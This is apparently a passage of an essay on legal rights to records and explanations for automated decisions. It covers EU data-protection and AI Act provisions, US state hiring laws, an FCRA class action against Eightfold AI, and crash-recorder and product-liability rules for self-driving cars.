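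Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing short online tasks, and they faced no legal responsibility for a wrong answer. Recruiters might do better because they know the job, or worse because they have more applications and less time. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that previous hiring experience didn't change how people responded to the AI, which is a reason not to assume that experience protects against bias. Crash investigators and expert auditors differ more from these participants than recruiters do, because they may have weeks to work on a case and can ask for the logs or re-run the decision.

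## Legal rights to records and reasons

Companies sometimes hand over their records voluntarily, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. When a company refuses, or says it doesn't have the data, as Tesla did after the Key Largo crash, the injured person needs a law that compels disclosure. Few of these laws entitle people to both the records and the reasons, and several of the most ambitious are not yet in effect.

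### Europe's right to an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), is the leading European case on the right to reasons. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

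CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this account didn't match the assessment that had lost her the contract.

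The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. So if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company has to explain how it reached the real one. It can't just hand over a complex formula or list every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result.

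An employer could meet that standard by telling a rejected applicant that she would have passed if her employment gap had been 18 months. She could dispute the length of the gap, or argue that penalizing gaps discriminates against people who have been ill. But the employer could choose whichever true counterfactual is least useful to her.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to get much more: the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, an applicant could recompute her own score and check whether the company had treated others consistently. The CJEU did not make all of this the minimum required disclosure.

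The GDPR right also has a large gap because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may reply that a recruiter made the decision. A 2023 CJEU ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakened that reply. As Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A match score that recruiters nearly always follow might count too, although SCHUFA was not about hiring. Experiments in which reviewers copied a tool's recommendations could help an applicant argue this, but records of how the employer's own recruiters acted would help more.

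The right of access may also shrink. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse data requests from people who abuse their access rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers could try to use that against applicants gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The law firm Freshfields reported in July 2026 that a package on data and cybersecurity was still under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

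### A right that nobody can use yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so an employer can't avoid it just because a recruiter made the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. For a job applicant like Derek Mobley, an explanation of the system's role could establish whether a recruiter ever looked at the score. Article 86 doesn't help crash victims, because cars aren't on the list of systems it covers.

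As of December 2026, Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, though not Article 86 itself. For the group that includes hiring tools, the new date is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of answers about the proposal, explained that Article 86 could formally apply in the meantime but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. This still holds, since the final text postpones the same rules.

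The same delay affects record-keeping. *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, will require employers to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. The logs could show which tool processed an application and when. But rejected applicants often take a long time to suspect the software, and an employer could have deleted the logs by then if it kept them for only six months.

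These rules cover a system already on the market before the 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private employer that buys a tool in 2026 and doesn't change it could therefore avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Most vendors update their products, but applicants may end up arguing about whether an update was "significant".

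Regulators will be able to get more information than applicants can. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the system, and that authority can demand the documents from the vendor or the employer. The EU's AI Office can order companies to explain the systems it supervises directly and to give it access to them, and it can fine companies for misleading answers. An applicant who suspects that a system used a proxy for a protected trait may do better to complain to one of these bodies than to ask for an explanation herself.

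AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the CJEU has since interpreted the GDPR broadly. That leaves Article 86 to cover mainly decisions in which a person played a real part. This probably includes most hiring decisions, if employers describe their recruiters' role accurately.

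### Whether a compelled explanation is worth having

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that lawmakers should not require post-hoc explanations. They call the usual methods "insincere-by-design" because nothing guarantees that they give the model's actual reasons. They also object that a single decision can have several such explanations, which makes them a poor guide to what someone should do differently. And because we blame people for the reasons they acted on, we can't use an explanation that may not give the real reasons to judge whether blame is fair.

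Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen see models simple enough to read as the alternative. Such models may sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine, but Babic and Cohen think lower accuracy is better than accepting what they call "fool's gold".

*Explainability and AI* (2024), by employment lawyers at Lewis Silkin, argues that people can't effectively challenge a decision without knowing which factors produced it. An audit may show that a tool rejects more women, but not why, and an employer may be able to justify some causes and not others. A human reviewer who sees only the scores can't tell why either. The CJEU reasoned similarly that people couldn't fully exercise their right to contest an automated decision without first understanding it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 of the EU AI Act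 should likewise give people the understanding they need to challenge a decision.

I think Babic and Cohen are right about any law that a company can satisfy with a plausible paragraph, and CK's experience supports their view. Their objection is weaker against a counterfactual that the company produces by re-running its real system, because an examiner with access to that system can check the result.

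The problem of choice remains, but the law could reduce it by letting the applicant choose the question. "Would I have passed with a graduation year of 2010?" is much harder to evade than "Why was I rejected?" The CJEU's judgment doesn't clearly give her the power to demand an answer to a question she chooses.

### American states

California has taken the most useful step for investigators. Since October 2025, its civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The data includes what went into a decision, the result, and anything used to customise the system for that employer. An expert would need much of this data, as well as the model, to re-run an application. The applicant normally has to sue or involve the state's civil-rights agency to get the records.

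Starting in 2027, California's privacy regulations will let people ask a covered business about the logic of an automated system that made a significant decision about them, such as a hiring decision, and how the business used the result. This right applies only if the system replaced or substantially replaced human decision-making, so employers can argue that their recruiters made the decision.

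Other states offer applicants less, or offer it less reliably:

- **Illinois** has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in hiring. The same law forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It doesn't give applicants a right to reasons. An older Illinois law lets applicants have AI-analysed interview videos deleted, which protects their privacy but could also destroy the recording an expert would need to repeat the analysis.
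- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that would give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision and a chance to correct wrong data. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then reopened the debate over its terms, so an applicant has to check which version, if any, covered her on the day of the decision.
- **Connecticut** amended its privacy law, with effect from July 2026, to let consumers question the results of automated profiling. The privacy law exempts data that employers collect and use when someone applies for a job, so it does little for applicants.

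New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish selection rates for groups, but it gives no individual an account of her own rejection.

### Treating a match score like a credit report

Two job applicants are trying to use a much older law, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports used for employment as well as for loans. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must give them a copy. They can then dispute errors with the company that compiled it.

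Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, on 20 January 2026. Their complaint, Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, also relies on California's reporting and unfair-competition laws. Their central allegation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, is that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers on applicants and scored their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs also say Eightfold labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a recruiter saw their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

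The case started in a California state court, but Akin Gump listed it in federal court by April. That month Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company says it isn't a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide.

An applicant's legal rights may depend heavily on where the data came from. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Eightfold of collecting data from online sources, including social media profiles. A company that gathers outside information about an applicant and sells an assessment of her looks much more like a credit bureau than software that compares a résumé with a job posting, which looks like an employer's own tool.

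*These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026) describes the suit as a test of whether applicants can see the data used to evaluate them. A win would most help someone whose file is wrong, like the student in the personality-software audit whose LinkedIn page the product linked to another person's email address. It might do less for someone with an accurate file and an unfair score. The Act doesn't require a reporting agency to include "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks for her file, so the employer's duty to hand over a copy of the report may be the better way to get the score. Neither the agency's duty nor the employer's requires anyone to explain how the software weighed an employment gap.

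### Crash reports and recorders

In the US, a 2021 federal standing order requires companies to report to NHTSA certain crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers some driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The reports contain little detail beyond the place, the speed, the injuries and a short narrative, but they also note what recordings exist, so a victim's lawyer can see what to ask for.

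In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, instead of one, and no longer have to report the most minor property damage. For driver-assistance systems, a tow alone no longer makes a crash reportable. These changes remove little that would explain a serious injury, though minor crashes can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The order already had a larger gap, because it doesn't require a crash report when a Waymo passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

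Investigators need the car's own records to establish what happened in the seconds before a crash. The recorders described in regulations hold much less information than the logs investigators used to explain the Tempe crash.

| Record | What it contains | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, accelerator use, seat belts and airbags, for a few seconds before an impact | How the car moved |
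| Data storage system for automated driving | When the system switched on or off, asked a driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre | Whether the software or a person was driving |
| The developer's own log | Detected objects, labels, predictions and planned paths | Why the software responded as it did |

US rules set a standard for event data recorders but don't require carmakers to fit them. The standard requires a recording when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds or when an airbag goes off, so it suits collisions between cars better than collisions with pedestrians, who are too light to slow a car that much. In Santa Monica, where the Waymo was reportedly travelling at 6 mph when it hit the student, an ordinary recorder might have saved nothing. US law also treats the data as the property of the car's owner or lessee, so an injured pedestrian generally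 needs that person's consent or a court order to get it.

The second kind of recorder is required by a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, which many countries apply but the US does not. It can settle disputes like those over Autopilot about whether the driver or the system was in control. It would add little in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, where control is not in dispute.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems requires more from manufacturers. Under the text that a UN working party approved in January 2026, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It must then monitor its cars on the road and report safety problems. A safety case could show investigators which risks the company had foreseen. For example, if it discussed children stepping out from queues of cars, investigators could compare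 its assumptions about speed with what the car did. But these documents go to the approval authorities, and victims would still have to go to court to get them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. They will be able to enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information. These powers come closest to a right to the developer's own log, but the inspectors must use them to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. Engineers may be more open with inspectors who aren't building a case against their employer, but the restriction also means that a victim can't rely on the inspectors to prove her claim. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

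### What the new product liability rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives crash victims more help in court. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. It treats software as a product, and a victim must prove that a defect in the product caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

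Suppose a driverless car that went on sale in 2027 hits a pedestrian in Munich. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. She could ask for the perception log, the planner's settings and the results of earlier tests. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective, so a company that wrongly claims not to have the data takes a serious risk.

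The claimant may get the log and still be unable to prove what went wrong, especially if the car runs on an end-to-end model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. This sensibly puts the burden of explaining the system on the company that built it, but she still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, such as a re-run in which the car brakes in time once engineers correct a label.

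A rejected applicant gets almost nothing from this directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A lost job opportunity is a purely financial loss, and the directive's preamble lists discrimination among the harms that don't trigger liability by themselves. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive with its own disclosure rules and presumptions, but withdrew it in 2025.

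European discrimination law gives a rejected job applicant weaker help than the crash victim gets. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that these laws don't entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An applicant could use an unanswered GDPR request in this way, whereas the crash victim's presumption follows automatically from a refusal to disclose.

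### Trade secrets

Companies in both sectors resist disclosure on the grounds that the evidence would reveal trade secrets, and this objection is sometimes reasonable. A competitor could learn a lot from the settings of a car's planning software, and applicants who knew the exact scoring formula might write their résumés to fit it.

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Product Liability Directive likewise lets judges order the disclosure of confidential evidence while protecting its confidentiality, and US judges often let only lawyers and experts see sensitive documents.

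Confidentiality arrangements can work well for one claimant, whose expert can privately inspect the model or log, but they do much less for later claimants. Cruise kept much of Exponent's analysis of the San Francisco crash out of the public copy. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative in a crash report confidential, though it is the part most likely to explain what the software did. In hiring, an expert might prove under a confidentiality order that a tool penalises employment gaps. If the vendor then settles, thousands of other people the tool rejected may never find out.
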